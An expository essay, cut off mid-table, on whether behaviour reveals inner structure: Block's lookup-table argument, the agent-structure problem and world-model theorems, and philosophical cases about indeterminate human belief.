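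With people, it is often hardest to settle where the planner stops and the reward begins. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. If neuroscientists traced every step from the digits to one woman's bid for a box of chocolates, they could still say either that the digits made her want the chocolates more for a minute or two, or that she wanted them no more than before and misjudged what they were worth to her. Most of us would say she made a mistake, and she would probably agree if someone told her about the digits. But then we are letting her later opinion decide what she wanted, and people's opinions of their own values can change with the order of an interviewer's questions.

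## A lookup table that acts like an agent

An engineer can learn what the variable x17 does by changing it and watching which colour the robot then pursues. That method doesn't work on a *giant lookup table*, a program that only looks up a stored answer for each possible input history. Changing one row of the table changes only one answer. Yet in principle a table could reproduce any policy that runs for a limited time, even a thoughtful person's.

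### An hour of conversation, written in advance

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, used a table of this kind to argue that behaviour doesn't settle whether a system thinks. He started from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The test is weak partly because people are easy to fool. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist, mostly by spotting words such as "father" and answering with a stock question. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

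Block therefore removed the judge from the definition. On his improved version, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. "Intelligent" here means having thought or reason at all. The definition refers to a capacity so that people who are paralysed or prefer to seem stupid can still count as intelligent.

This definition avoids the usual objections to defining mental states by behaviour. Pain behaviour isn't enough for pain, because an actor can fake pain without feeling any. But it is hard to see how anyone without intelligence could fake intelligence perfectly, whatever questions they were asked.

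Block describes a machine that holds a typed conversation by looking up its replies. A team of programmers lists every conversation that two parties could type in an hour in which the second party always replies sensibly. The list is finite because there are only so many things anyone can type in an hour. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might choose the ones Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

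The machine has a sensible reply to everything, so it counts as intelligent under the definition. Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, that is because a programmer thought of it. He compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also produces sensible replies that somebody else thought up. Unlike the person at the other end of the radio, though, the programmers thought up their replies before anyone asked the question.

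He extends the argument from conversation to everything a body can do. He imagines Martians whose eyes send their brains a series of pictures made of black and white dots, like newspaper photographs. Nobody would call them unintelligent for that reason. But there are only finitely many such series of a given length, so programmers could list a suitable movement for each one and put the list into a robot.

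Block doesn't require thinkers to work the way people do. If Martians wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, he would call them intelligent even if psychologists found that their minds worked quite differently from ours. He only claims that at least one way of producing sensible behaviour isn't thinking. He admits that he can't say exactly what the machine lacks, beyond a certain "richness" of processing. But he doesn't need to, just as a person can reject a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive without having a better one.

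Someone who accepts all this has to give up behavioural definitions of thought. Ada can keep her view, because she claims only that systems running the same algorithm have the same beliefs, and Aunt Bertha and the machine run different algorithms.

### Too big to build

The obvious objection is that nobody could ever build the table. Even much smaller tables grow quickly. Suppose a robot has ten on/off sensors, so it receives one of 1,024 possible inputs at each step, and it runs for only ten steps. By the last step there are 1,024¹⁰ possible input histories, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If each row stores a single bit, such as "left" or "right", the rows for the last step alone would fill about 160 million billion one-terabyte drives. Each further step needs 1,024 times as many rows as the one before.

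For conversation, Block quotes an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. He supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation has a hundred sentences. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He also describes a version of the table that stores only one reply to each remark, but it still needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches if the judge types fifty of the hundred sentences.

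He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible. The definition is supposed to be an account of what intelligence is, so one conceivable case of the behaviour without the intelligence refutes it. He also tries to make the machine more realistic. The programmers could limit the test to Basic English, which has 850 words, or combine a smaller table with tricks like those of the psychiatrist program. The machine needn't be perfect either, since most people would get bored and ramble during a long test.

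Dennett suggested defending the definition differently, by adding that the system must produce its sensible replies without an exponential explosion, meaning that its need for memory or time must not multiply at every step. The table fails this condition and people presumably meet it. Block objects that people may fail it too, because human brains may only delay the explosion long enough to be useful, and a clever enough table might do the same. He also describes a computer that calculates the path of every particle in someone's body and moves a robot accordingly. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so it avoids the explosion, but Block thinks it wouldn't be intelligent either. This example is weaker than the table, as he partly admits, because a simulation of every particle in a brain goes through a counterpart of everything the brain does, and many people would say that includes thinking.

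His best answer to Dennett is that accepting the amendment means no longer defining intelligence by behaviour, because whether a system avoids a combinatorial explosion depends on how it produces its replies.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, instead holds that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. The machine's behaviour differs from a person's in at least one way, since it has nothing to say when the hour is up. Block pointed out that people eventually stop talking too, because they die. An opponent could answer that a person would carry on if they had unlimited memory and never died or lost interest. Block accepts this, because the opponent has to distinguish a person's memory from their motives and their grasp of language to say it, and these are facts about what goes on inside.

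So the definition still fails, however large the table is. But the size does matter when we meet an actual machine that talks sensibly for an hour, because the machine can't be using a list of 10⁷⁵⁰ replies and must work some other way.

### Who filled in the rows

People also object that the table's intelligence is borrowed. Block's remarks about the pun suggest this, and so does his story of Jones, who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves and playing them against the other. Jones's games are no evidence of his own ability, because the grandmasters chose the moves.

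But Block thinks the table is unintelligent because its processing is elementary, not because it echoes its programmers' intelligence. He thinks the same table would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it with no programmers. The table's origin explains why its replies look intelligent even though the machine has no intelligence.

Such an accident is possible but extremely unlikely. If each of the 2¹⁰⁰ rows for the robot's last step has one right answer, and someone fills them in by tossing a coin, the chance of getting them all right is 1 in 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. In practice, anyone who found a good table could be confident that something intelligent had helped make it.

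Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He used "agent-like architecture" to mean roughly a world model, a goal, and a search through possible outputs for one that the model predicts will lead to the goal. He stressed that the question was vague, and that the real task was to define its terms so that the answer would be a true and useful "yes". He thought this was probably impossible but worth trying.

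The table looks like an immediate counterexample, so Garrabrant proposed a longer version of the claim. If a program behaves like an agent, there must be agent-like architecture in at least one of these places:

- the program itself;
- the causal history of the program;
- the process that brought the program to our attention.

Block's table falls under the causal history, because the programmers had to work out the replies. The last item covers a less obvious case, a short, easily written program that prints every possible table for the ten-step robot. One of those tables will be excellent, but the program doesn't have to identify it and its author doesn't have to know which one it is. Somebody still has to pick it out, though. The number giving its position in the list is about as long as the table itself, and choosing that number takes as much work as filling in the rows.

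### The wasp and its ancestors

A commenter tested the longer claim on the Sphex wasp. In a story that philosophers often repeat, the wasp drags a paralysed cricket to the edge of her burrow, goes in to inspect it, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres away during the inspection, she drags it back to the edge and inspects the burrow again, and she does this every time the cricket is moved. Real wasps sometimes break the routine, but the wasp in the story is like a small lookup table, giving the same response to the same stimulus.

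The commenter asked whether the wasp is a non-agent or part of a larger agent. Perhaps evolution did the searching, and the places where her ancestors lived and died served as its world model. The commenter pointed out that if we allow this, Garrabrant's claim is almost certainly true. Nothing reliably brings about a specific outcome without information about that outcome. If any source of such information counts as a world model, and any process that gathers it counts as a search, we will always find both somewhere.

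Garrabrant wanted his definition to cover evolution. But he suspected that evolution alone couldn't produce behaviour much more agent-like than the wasp's, unless it first produced animals that do some searching of their own. This would be a more interesting result than the commenter's, from which we learn nothing about the wasp herself. We can know that evolution shaped her routine without knowing whether she will give up after the fortieth inspection.

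Garrabrant saw another obstacle in Rice's theorem, which concerns what programs do rather than how they are written. If some programs have a behavioral property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. For example, a program might search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and start behaving like an agent only if it finds one. Mathematicians have been looking for such a number since the eighteenth century. We would have to know whether one exists to know whether the program will ever behave like an agent.

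Rice's theorem rules out an architecture that a careful reader could always recognise in the code and that a program has if and only if it behaves like an agent. Checking for that architecture would be a way to decide from the code alone whether any program behaves like an agent, and the theorem shows that no procedure can do this. The theorem leaves room for weaker claims. Every program that behaves like an agent might have a recognisable architecture that some other programs, such as the number-hunting program, would also have. Or the link between architecture and behaviour might hold for most programs and fail for a few. Garrabrant hoped that a claim about probabilities that also took the program's history into account might avoid this problem.

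### Bombs, germs and borrowed exploits

In 2022, John Wentworth restated the problem in terms of a system that *robustly* steers far-away parts of the world into a small portion of their possible states. The claim to prove is that such a system very probably contains a world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as the steering becomes more powerful. He used "search process" to mean a fairly self-contained part that the rest of the system uses through a narrow interface, not a procedure that tries every possible action.

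Alex Flint, whose optimising systems include building sites and trees, offered some possible counterexamples:

- A nuclear bomb changes everything for miles around and has no model of any of it.
- A virus that spreads through a population steers millions of people into coughing.
- A computer waits 24 hours and then takes over thousands of others, using a security flaw that its owner discovered.
- A species spreads from one valley across a continent and changes the land as it goes.

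The bomb is the easiest case because the ruins could be arranged in a vast number of ways, so the bomb doesn't steer anything into a small portion of its possible states. The virus and the computer do, but not robustly. They fail once people develop immunity or fix the flaw, whereas an agent would look for another way in. Another commenter's suggested standard was a thermostat that could keep a room at the right temperature even if a hostile civilisation were trying to cool it. The spreading species is harder, for the same reason as the wasp. If its adaptations keep up with whatever opposes it, evolution is doing the adapting, and it isn't clear that "world model" and "search" are good names for what evolution does.

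One reader tried to exclude the computer by arguing that very few arrangements of its memory include a working attack, so the example is likely only if we also count the owner, who does have a world model. Flint replied that very few arrangements of a heap of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen include a programmer who wants to take over the internet. The attack is much simpler than the programmer, so it should be more likely to arise by chance. So we can't just count arrangements and stop when we reach a person. We also need a principled account of how far back in a system's history to look.

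Flint's most troublesome example is a program he sketched that interleaves modelling and planning, and its history isn't missing. An agent could first build a world model and then search for a plan, doing both by making many small improvements. The interleaved program keeps a current plan and improves it against samples of possible worlds, without ever storing a best model of the world or probabilities for different models. In the long run it should arrive at the same plan as the first agent. Someone who had only the interleaved program's machine code might never be able to say which part was modelling and which was planning.

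The second program needs more computation, and Flint thought this might save Wentworth's claim. Perhaps someone could prove that the most efficient version of such a program has to keep modelling and planning separate. The claim would then apply only to efficient agents.

### Ruling out tables by their length

Program length is the easiest of a program's resources to measure. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) uses it to exclude the table without considering the table's history. Altair led a team of six that tried to state Garrabrant's question mathematically, and they produced a framework in which someone might eventually state a theorem.

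The framework consists of a policy and an environment, each with its own internal state. At every step, the environment sends the policy an observation, the policy updates its memory and sends back an action, and the environment changes in response. Here "policy" includes the program that produces the actions, because Altair needs to ask about the program's structure. We run each policy from a class of policies in every environment from a class of environments, and score it by how well things go across all of those environments up to time t.

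The environments must be varied. If they were all mazes without loops, a policy that kept to the left-hand wall would always get out, and nobody would learn anything about agency from its success. Likewise, the warehouse cart's subtraction program would get a perfect score if every floor were empty.

Then we discard every policy whose score is too low. The remaining policies include lookup tables, because for any successful policy there is a table that takes the same actions. To exclude these tables, we also discard every policy whose description is longer than some limit. A table needs a row for every history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with time, while an ordinary program can run for longer without needing a longer description.

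The torch robot's table, for example, has 1,024 rows for the last of ten moments of click or silence, and 2¹⁰⁰ rows for the last of a hundred. The flip program is the same few lines in both cases. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, written by Alfred Harwood in 2025, adds that a table still grows with the number of entries even when they are compressed as efficiently as possible. In the torch robot's table, half the entries are "hold" and half are "hang up", so a code that gives shorter names to more common entries saves no space. We could shorten the table a lot by using the fact that each entry depends only on whether the number of clicks is even, but then we would have written the flip program.

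Altair needs two further adjustments. First, the length limit must leave room for at least one real agent, because if it is too strict, no good policy is short enough. Second, Altair measures how far each policy falls short of the ideal score. A policy can get only a limited number of different scores in a limited time, so if we keep raising the pass mark, eventually no policy passes.

Finally, we need a degree of agent structure. We can write it S(π), and let it be 1 for an ideal agent with a world model, a planner and a representation of its values, and 0 for a table. The hoped-for theorem would supply a function f such that

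S(π) ≥ f(length of π, running time, shortfall from the ideal score)

for every policy π, where f approaches 1 as the running time grows and the shortfall and the permitted length shrink. Someone who knew how long a program was, how long it had run and how well it had done could then work out the least amount of agent structure it must contain.

Altair says that this statement isn't yet even a conjecture, because nobody has defined S, which is the hardest part. The inequality is also trivially true if f is always 0. It may turn out that some short, non-agent-like programs do perfectly in every environment, or that no procedure can decide how much agent structure a program has.

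The length limit also admits programs that most people would hesitate to call agents. On its first day, a short program could work out the best action for every possible history and store the results in an enormous table. From then on, it would only look actions up. Its description is short because it contains a planner, but the planner never runs after the first day.

### Reading a probability off a policy

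*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof for one part of agent-like architecture, the world model. It proves that a system that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have a policy from which we can calculate how its environment works. The proof assumes very little about the system, which might have learned by trial and error and have no part that anyone designed to represent the world.

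They do assume a simple environment with a finite number of states. The agent can always see the current state, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions. When it takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). A *world model* is an estimate of these probabilities with a known limit on its error.

The agent is a policy that takes a goal as well as a history and returns an action, with no randomness. A goal is a sequence of steps such as "get to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences, any of which will do. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's *depth*. The agent must satisfy a *regret bound* for every goal up to depth n:

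chance that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − δ) × chance that the best possible policy succeeds.

If δ is 0.1 and the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. This condition doesn't require the agent to be rational in any other sense.

The proof consists of a procedure for extracting the probabilities, which works by giving the agent a choice. Suppose a robot can push a door with a sticky latch, and each push opens it with probability 0.7. We don't know this number but we can give the robot goals. We tell it to do either of these:

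- sound its horn now, then push the closed door ten times, with the door opening *at most* k times;
- flash its light now, then push the closed door ten times, with the door opening *more than* k times.

The robot can't influence how often the door opens. It can only choose the more likely result, and its first move commits it to that choice. We ask for its first move for each integer k from 0 to 10.

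| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | flash |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | flash |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | horn |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | horn |

The robot switches from its light to its horn at k = 7, so we estimate the probability as 7/10 without ever seeing it push the door. A robot with δ = 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because the worse option is never within 10% of the better one. A robot with δ = 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8, which makes our estimate less certain.

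In general, if p is the true probability and p̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Each push adds two steps to the goal, getting to the door and seeing what happens, and the horn or light adds one more, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21. With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the formula limits the error to about 0.15. With a thousand pushes, the depth is 2,001 and the limit is about 0.015. So the policy of an agent that is good at very long goals must contain very accurate information.

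The result doesn't extend to agents that only pursue immediate results. If pushing opens the door more often than pulling, such an agent will push, whether the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.2 or 0.9 and 0.8. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can extract useful limits on the probabilities from a perfect agent of this kind. The theorem also doesn't apply to the torch robot or a thermostat, because neither can take on a new goal.

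They tested a simplified procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents became competent at deeper goals. In practice, then, the procedure can work on agents that don't meet the strict bound, at least in an environment this small.

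### Agents that toss coins or cannot see

Real agents often act partly at random and rarely observe their whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

For an agent that chooses at random, we look at which first move it makes more often. This works only if δ is below 0.5. An agent with δ = 0.5 could toss a fair coin between horn and light every time, and we would learn nothing from its first moves. The guarantee is also weaker. For the door, with a thousand pushes and δ = 0.1, the limit on the error is about 0.020 instead of 0.015. Cifuentes finds this natural, since an algorithm that makes random choices can solve many problems with less understanding than it would otherwise need.

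The extension to agents that can't see everything is more surprising, because it holds even if every state looks the same. If our robot is blindfolded and can't tell whether the door has opened, it can wander at random and will eventually push the closed door ten times, because the goal has no deadline. It may never find out that it has achieved the goal. The robot still has to know which result is more likely to choose its first move, but no later move requires any knowledge.

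This depends on stating the goals in terms of what really happens. If we only ask the robot to bring about certain *observations*, a blindfolded robot doesn't need to know anything about the door. A deadline might also undermine the proof, since wandering at random would no longer be enough.

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. "At most seven openings in ten" covers many different sequences of openings and failures, but the agent only needs to choose between two sequences at a time, such as three openings in a row or a single failure. For our door, the chances of these are 0.7³ = 0.343 and 0.3, so a perfect agent chooses the three openings. If we ask for four openings in a row instead, their chance falls to 0.24 and the agent chooses the failure. From these two choices, we can infer that the door's probability of opening is between 0.682 and 0.725.

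### A world model with no model in it

The extraction procedure uses only the policy, so it gives the same result for any two programs with the same policy, even if one is a lookup table. Perfect performance on goals without deadlines would require an infinite table, but a long enough finite one satisfies the regret bound for any δ above 0. To find the probability for the sticky door, we read just eleven of the table's rows. The rows for k = 0 to 6 contain "flash" and those for k = 7 to 10 contain "horn", but the number 0.7 isn't stored anywhere in the table.

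If a world model is any information in a system from which we can compute the effects of its actions, then the table contains one. The information comes from the table, whereas someone who credits a file converter with knowledge of prime numbers supplies that knowledge themselves. Without the table, we would have to push the door many times to learn what we can learn from the table by counting to seven.

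But in this sense, any system competent enough to meet the theorem's conditions has a world model by virtue of its policy alone, whatever its internal structure. A definition of agency that requires a world model therefore can't distinguish Block's kind of machine from a planner. Richens and colleagues claim that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent plans with it or knows anything about its environment.

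We have to distinguish the two systems by how their information is arranged. Suppose a planning program stores 0.7 in one place and calculates its first moves from it. If an engineer changes the number to 0.4, the robot will switch to its horn at k = 4 instead of 7, and every other plan that involves the door will change too. To get the same behavior from the table, the engineer would have to find all the relevant rows, work out a new answer for each and write it in. The planner has something that *stands for* the door's stickiness, whereas the table has only the consequences of it. This difference would support a structural definition of a world model, though Flint's interleaved program, which also stores no model in one place, might fail the same test.

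Whether the table believes that the door opens seven times in ten depends on the account of belief. Someone who defines belief by outward behaviour has to say the same about the table as about the planner. Fodor would deny that the table has the belief, because it has no inner sentence about the door to reason with. Dennett's test of short descriptions supports attributing the belief, since a few words about what the table wants and how sticky it takes the door to be can replace an astronomical number of rows. This is awkward for Dennett if he also wants to deny that such tables are intelligent, on the grounds of how they work.

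An engineer who hopes to read beliefs off a program also can't tell from the source code alone whether the regret bound holds. Checking the bound requires knowing how well the best possible policy would do, and that depends on the door. Suppose somebody oils the latch, so that the door now opens 95% of the time, and nobody changes the robot. The procedure still gives 0.7, but the robot no longer satisfies the regret bound, so the theorem no longer connects that number with the door.

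We might say that the robot now has a false belief. Richens and colleagues describe a version of their theorem that fits this idea. It assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible by the standard of its own model, rather than in the real world. The same procedure then recovers that model, whether it is true or false. This assumption is reasonable for the planner, and an engineer can check it by finding the stored 0.7. For the table, it presupposes that the table has a model of its own that could be wrong.

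## People whose beliefs are unclear

People have beliefs, and some of those beliefs are false. But competent speakers who have heard the same story about a person can still disagree about whether that person believes a particular thing. If they disagree only because they can't see inside the person's head, a complete record of the algorithm that the person's brain runs should end the disagreement.

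### What happened to McKinley

Mrs T was a real woman who worked for the family of the philosopher Stephen Stich when he was a child. She had followed politics closely when she was young, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her. In her seventies she began to lose her memory. She forgot who had won a recent Senate race, then how the Senate differed from the House, then who George Washington was.

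In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief* (1983), Stich gives a slightly idealised version of a conversation from the last weeks of a woman's life. When someone asked her what had happened to McKinley, she answered at once that he had been assassinated. But she couldn't say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination is, or what dying is.

Stich asked people whether Mrs T believed at that time that McKinley was assassinated, and almost everyone gave a clear "no". She certainly believed it once, but she lost the surrounding knowledge gradually, so it is hard to say when she stopped. Children go through the reverse process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a child who learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" long before understanding it. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker thinks that at some point the child half believes it, because the child can rule out some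 alternatives (that Daddy drives a bus, say) but not others.

Stich argued against the theory that beliefs are sentences in the brain, and that two such sentences are the same belief if they have the same *potential* causes and effects. He imagined a tiny screen in Mrs T's head from which the illness erased one sentence after another, until "McKinley was assassinated" was almost the only one left. That sentence still has all the potential effects it had before. For example, if someone restored the sentence "people who are assassinated die", she would conclude that McKinley is dead. The theory therefore implies that she still has the same belief about McKinley, but nearly everyone Stich asked said she doesn't.

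Stich makes the same point about his son, who said at age eight that E = mc². Stich thought the boy's belief was very different from the one he would express with the same words if he grew up to study physics. The boy lacked a large number of related beliefs.

We should be careful with polls of this kind, since Stich himself warns that people's judgements about what imaginary people believe often change when he rewords the question. Hewson, in *Empirical Evidence Regarding the Folk Psychological Concept of Belief*, tested another of his examples, in which two men a century apart make the same remark about two different politicians nicknamed "Ike". Most of the people Stich had asked were at first inclined to say that the men had different beliefs. Hewson gave written versions of the story to 15 psychology students and 135 people who answered an appeal by email. Some versions stressed what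 the politicians had in common and others their differences, and some told readers that the purpose was to predict what the speakers would do. She concluded that, contrary to Stich's claim, people tend to sort beliefs by their potential causes and effects. She didn't test Mrs T, whose case is more extreme, but her result is a reason not to rely on what a philosopher's acquaintances say.

### A professor and a notebook

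Juliet is a professor who says that student athletes are just as capable as other students. She has good evidence for this. The head of her department has just completed a study that found no difference, and Juliet's own records show that her athletes did slightly better. Yet when two football players come to her office, she patiently explains the basics and doesn't notice how intelligent their questions are. With the next two students, who play no sport, she goes straight into an advanced discussion. She is surprised when one of the players writes the best essay in the course. In the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's original version of the story, her prejudice is about race.

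Juliet sincerely says that athletes are as capable as other people. To judge whether she believes it, we can look at what she says and the evidence she accepts, or at how she treats people and what surprises her.

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine two people who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries, so he looks up the address and goes there too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. It is less clear whether Otto believed it before he opened the notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that he did, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

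Clark and Chalmers don't count every written record as a belief. They count the address in Otto's notebook because he uses the notebook constantly, can consult it easily, and trusts what he finds there without checking. He also accepted the address when he wrote it down, although they were less sure that a belief requires this.

An obvious objection is that Otto believes only that the address is *in the notebook*, and that this belief leads him to look. Clark and Chalmers reply that we could equally say Inga believes only that the address is in her memory. They think this explanation is as unnatural for Otto as it is for Inga, because he reaches for his notebook without thinking. This is a fair reply about why Otto makes the trip, but Inga would also be surprised to see the museum on 51st Street, whereas Otto would be surprised only after checking his notebook.

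Clark and Chalmers also imagine Twin Otto, whose body and brain are exactly like Otto's but who once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. If Clark and Chalmers are right, the two men have different beliefs although their brains run the same algorithm. Ada, who holds that the algorithm fixes the beliefs, can answer that the notebook is part of the system, so the stored state of the whole system differs. She then has to say whether a phone is also part of its owner.

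### The year Queen Elizabeth died

Philosophers usually treat knowledge as a kind of belief, so that nobody can know something without believing it. In 1966 Colin Radford proposed a counterexample. A student is sure he knows no English history, but when asked for dates he gets many right, including the year Queen Elizabeth I died, and feels throughout that he is guessing. Radford thought the student knew the date without believing it. David Armstrong replied that the case wasn't clear enough to test a theory, and Radford answered that perhaps it was.

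Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel, in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P* (2013), gave passers-by at the University of Wisconsin at Madison a questionnaire with a version of the story. In their version, Kate has studied hard for a history exam and recited the date to a friend a few hours earlier. As she reaches the last question, the teacher announces that one minute is left. She panics, can't remember anything, decides she has to guess, and writes "1603", which is correct.

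Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel had thirty people read a story about Kate and asked them whether she *knew* that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, and 26 said yes. They asked another thirty readers of the same story whether she *believed* it, and only 11 said yes. They did the same with four other stories, and each person saw one story and one question.

| Story | Say the person knows | Say the person believes |
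|---|---|---|
| Kate writes the right date and thinks it is a guess | 87% | 37% |
| Juliet says athletes are as capable and treats them as if they weren't | 63% | 23% |
| Jamie has just seen a film about aliens in taps, and shouts when a friend turns on the water | 83% | 30% |
| Ben has read that a bridge is closed, but absent-mindedly drives towards it | 67% | 50% |
| Tim dismisses all the evidence of his wife's affair, but grows anxious when she is late | 87% | 67% |

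With groups of thirty, the differences for Ben and Tim could be due to chance, but the other three are too large for that. Nobody answered both questions, so no one in the survey said that Kate knew the date and didn't believe it. But if the two groups were alike, at least half would have said so if asked both questions. When Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel asked another forty people whether it is possible in general to know something without believing it, 21 said yes.

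Perhaps people denied that Kate believed the date only because "she knew it" is the stronger claim. To check this, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel changed the story so that she wrote "1613", a wrong date that she therefore couldn't know. The share who said she believed it was 27%, close to the original 37%. They also used a story about a man who watches a tree fall in his garden, and people readily said both that he knew it had fallen and that he believed it.

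Another of their checks is less reassuring. When they asked whether Kate *thought* that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, 77% said yes. They suggest that some people took "thought" to mean "guessed". If so, others may have taken "believed" to mean "felt sure", and Kate didn't feel sure.

Rose and Schaffer (2013), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, defend the traditional view by distinguishing two ways of believing something. The encyclopedia's example is Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. He believes this *occurrently* when the thought is in his mind, and *dispositionally* the rest of the time. Rose and Schaffer hold that Kate still has the dispositional belief, and that this is the kind that matters for knowledge. When they asked specifically about dispositional belief, people's answers fitted the traditional view. This is good evidence that most people will agree that Kate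 believes the date in some sense, but weaker evidence that they had that sense in mind when nobody had pointed it out to them. Murray, Sytsma and Livengood reported four further studies in *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) and concluded that philosophers shouldn't take the traditional view for granted.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel explain the gap with an idea from Gilbert Ryle, who held that "know" refers to a capacity and "believe" to a tendency. A juggler may know how to keep six balls in the air and still drop them on most attempts. Similarly, Kate has the date and could use it, and Juliet has the facts about athletes and could act on them, but neither does so consistently. On this account, people expect more consistency from someone who believes something than from someone who knows it.

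### With the whole brain on record

Suppose that neuroscientists now obtain the complete algorithm of each person's brain and can rerun it in any circumstances. Philosophers disagree about whether the neuroscientists would then know what each person believes.

Schwitzgebel is a dispositionalist, so he judges what Juliet believes by what she is apt to say, do and feel. She has some of the dispositions of a person who believes that athletes are as capable as others but lacks the rest, so she is *in between* believing it and not believing it. When he and Myers-Schulz first wrote about such cases (2010), he said only that the people in them don't *determinately* believe. On his view, the neuroscientists would learn a great deal about when Juliet will be fair, but they wouldn't find a further fact about whether she really believes what she says. Likewise, if a man faces angry dogs calmly but can't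 bring himself to visit a dentist, we can list what he will and won't face, and it would be odd to go on asking whether he is really brave.

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum argued against this view in *Against Dispositionalism* (2018). They hold that a belief is a stored representation that *explains* a person's dispositions. If so, the neuroscientists could find out what Juliet believes by looking for what her brain stores and uses in the right way. They might find one representation that athletes are as capable as others and another that they are less capable, with different situations calling up different ones. Juliet would then fully hold two contradictory beliefs. Mandelbaum has argued elsewhere that many prejudices consist of unconscious beliefs and not just associations between ideas.

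Brains probably don't store everything that people believe, though. You believe that there are fewer than nine planets, fewer than ten and so on, but you probably don't have a separate representation for each number. According to the encyclopedia, defenders of stored representations usually count these as *implicit* beliefs, which a person can quickly work out from something stored. But quickness is a matter of degree. If you take two seconds to see that the number of planets is the cube of 2, and a minute to see that it is the sixth Fibonacci number, someone could read both times exactly from the record of your brain and still not know which is quick enough to count as an implicit belief.

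Brian Weatherson (2024), in a chapter called *Belief*, looks at what people reason *from*. To believe something, in his sense, is roughly to be willing to use it as a starting point when deciding what to do or what to think. His example is two fans of the Boston Red Sox, the baseball team that won the World Series in 2004. Someone offers each of them a free choice between two bets:

- Bet A pays $50 if the Red Sox win this year.
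- Bet B pays $60 if this year's winner is the team that won in 2004.

Sully takes it for granted that the Red Sox won in 2004. He sees that bet B pays more if they win again and that neither bet pays if they don't, so he takes B. Mack also takes B, but he doesn't treat the year as settled. He wonders whether it might have been 2005, then decides that it was very probably 2004, so B is probably better.

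We could separate them with another offer. Suppose Mack is 90% sure of the year and is certain that no other team that might have won in 2004 will win this year. For every $50 that bet A is worth to him, bet B is worth 0.9 × 60, or $54. If we cut B's prize to $51, it is worth only $45.90 and he switches to A, whereas Sully stays with B. But this works only if both men reason well. Weatherson says that for people who aren't perfectly rational, what they start from and what they end up doing can be as far apart as you like. If Mack were bad at multiplication, he might stay with B too. The neuroscientists could tell the two apart, because they would find a step in Mack's brain that allows for the possibility that another team won in 2004.

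On this view, what people believe can also change with the question they are considering. Stella is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam, but she wouldn't bet her life on it to win a penny. Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder think it implausible that she would stop believing it just because someone offered her the bet. Weatherson answers that if she still believed it, she would also believe that taking the bet would win her a penny and lose her nothing, so refusing would make no sense. I find his answer convincing for belief in his sense, though most people would probably be surprised to hear that Stella had stopped believing this about steel.

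Weatherson turns the idea into two conditions, which he thinks are roughly enough for belief. First, you believe something only if there is some possible decision in which you would take it as given. Second, assuming it is true must not change your answer to any question you are currently interested in. In the exam, Kate wonders how likely her answer is to be right. If Elizabeth died in 1603, it is certain to be right, but without that assumption Kate thinks it is only a guess. So she fails the second condition during the last minute of the exam, though she may have met it an hour earlier.

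Here is how the three views apply to all four people. None of these philosophers has judged every case, so for several entries we applied their definitions ourselves.

| What the person may believe | Schwitzgebel | Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum | Weatherson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs T: McKinley was assassinated | in between for years, then hardly at all | yes, if the stored item still means that | unclear, because she may be reasoning only from the words |
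| Juliet: athletes are as capable | in between | yes, and probably the opposite too | yes at a meeting, perhaps not in her office |
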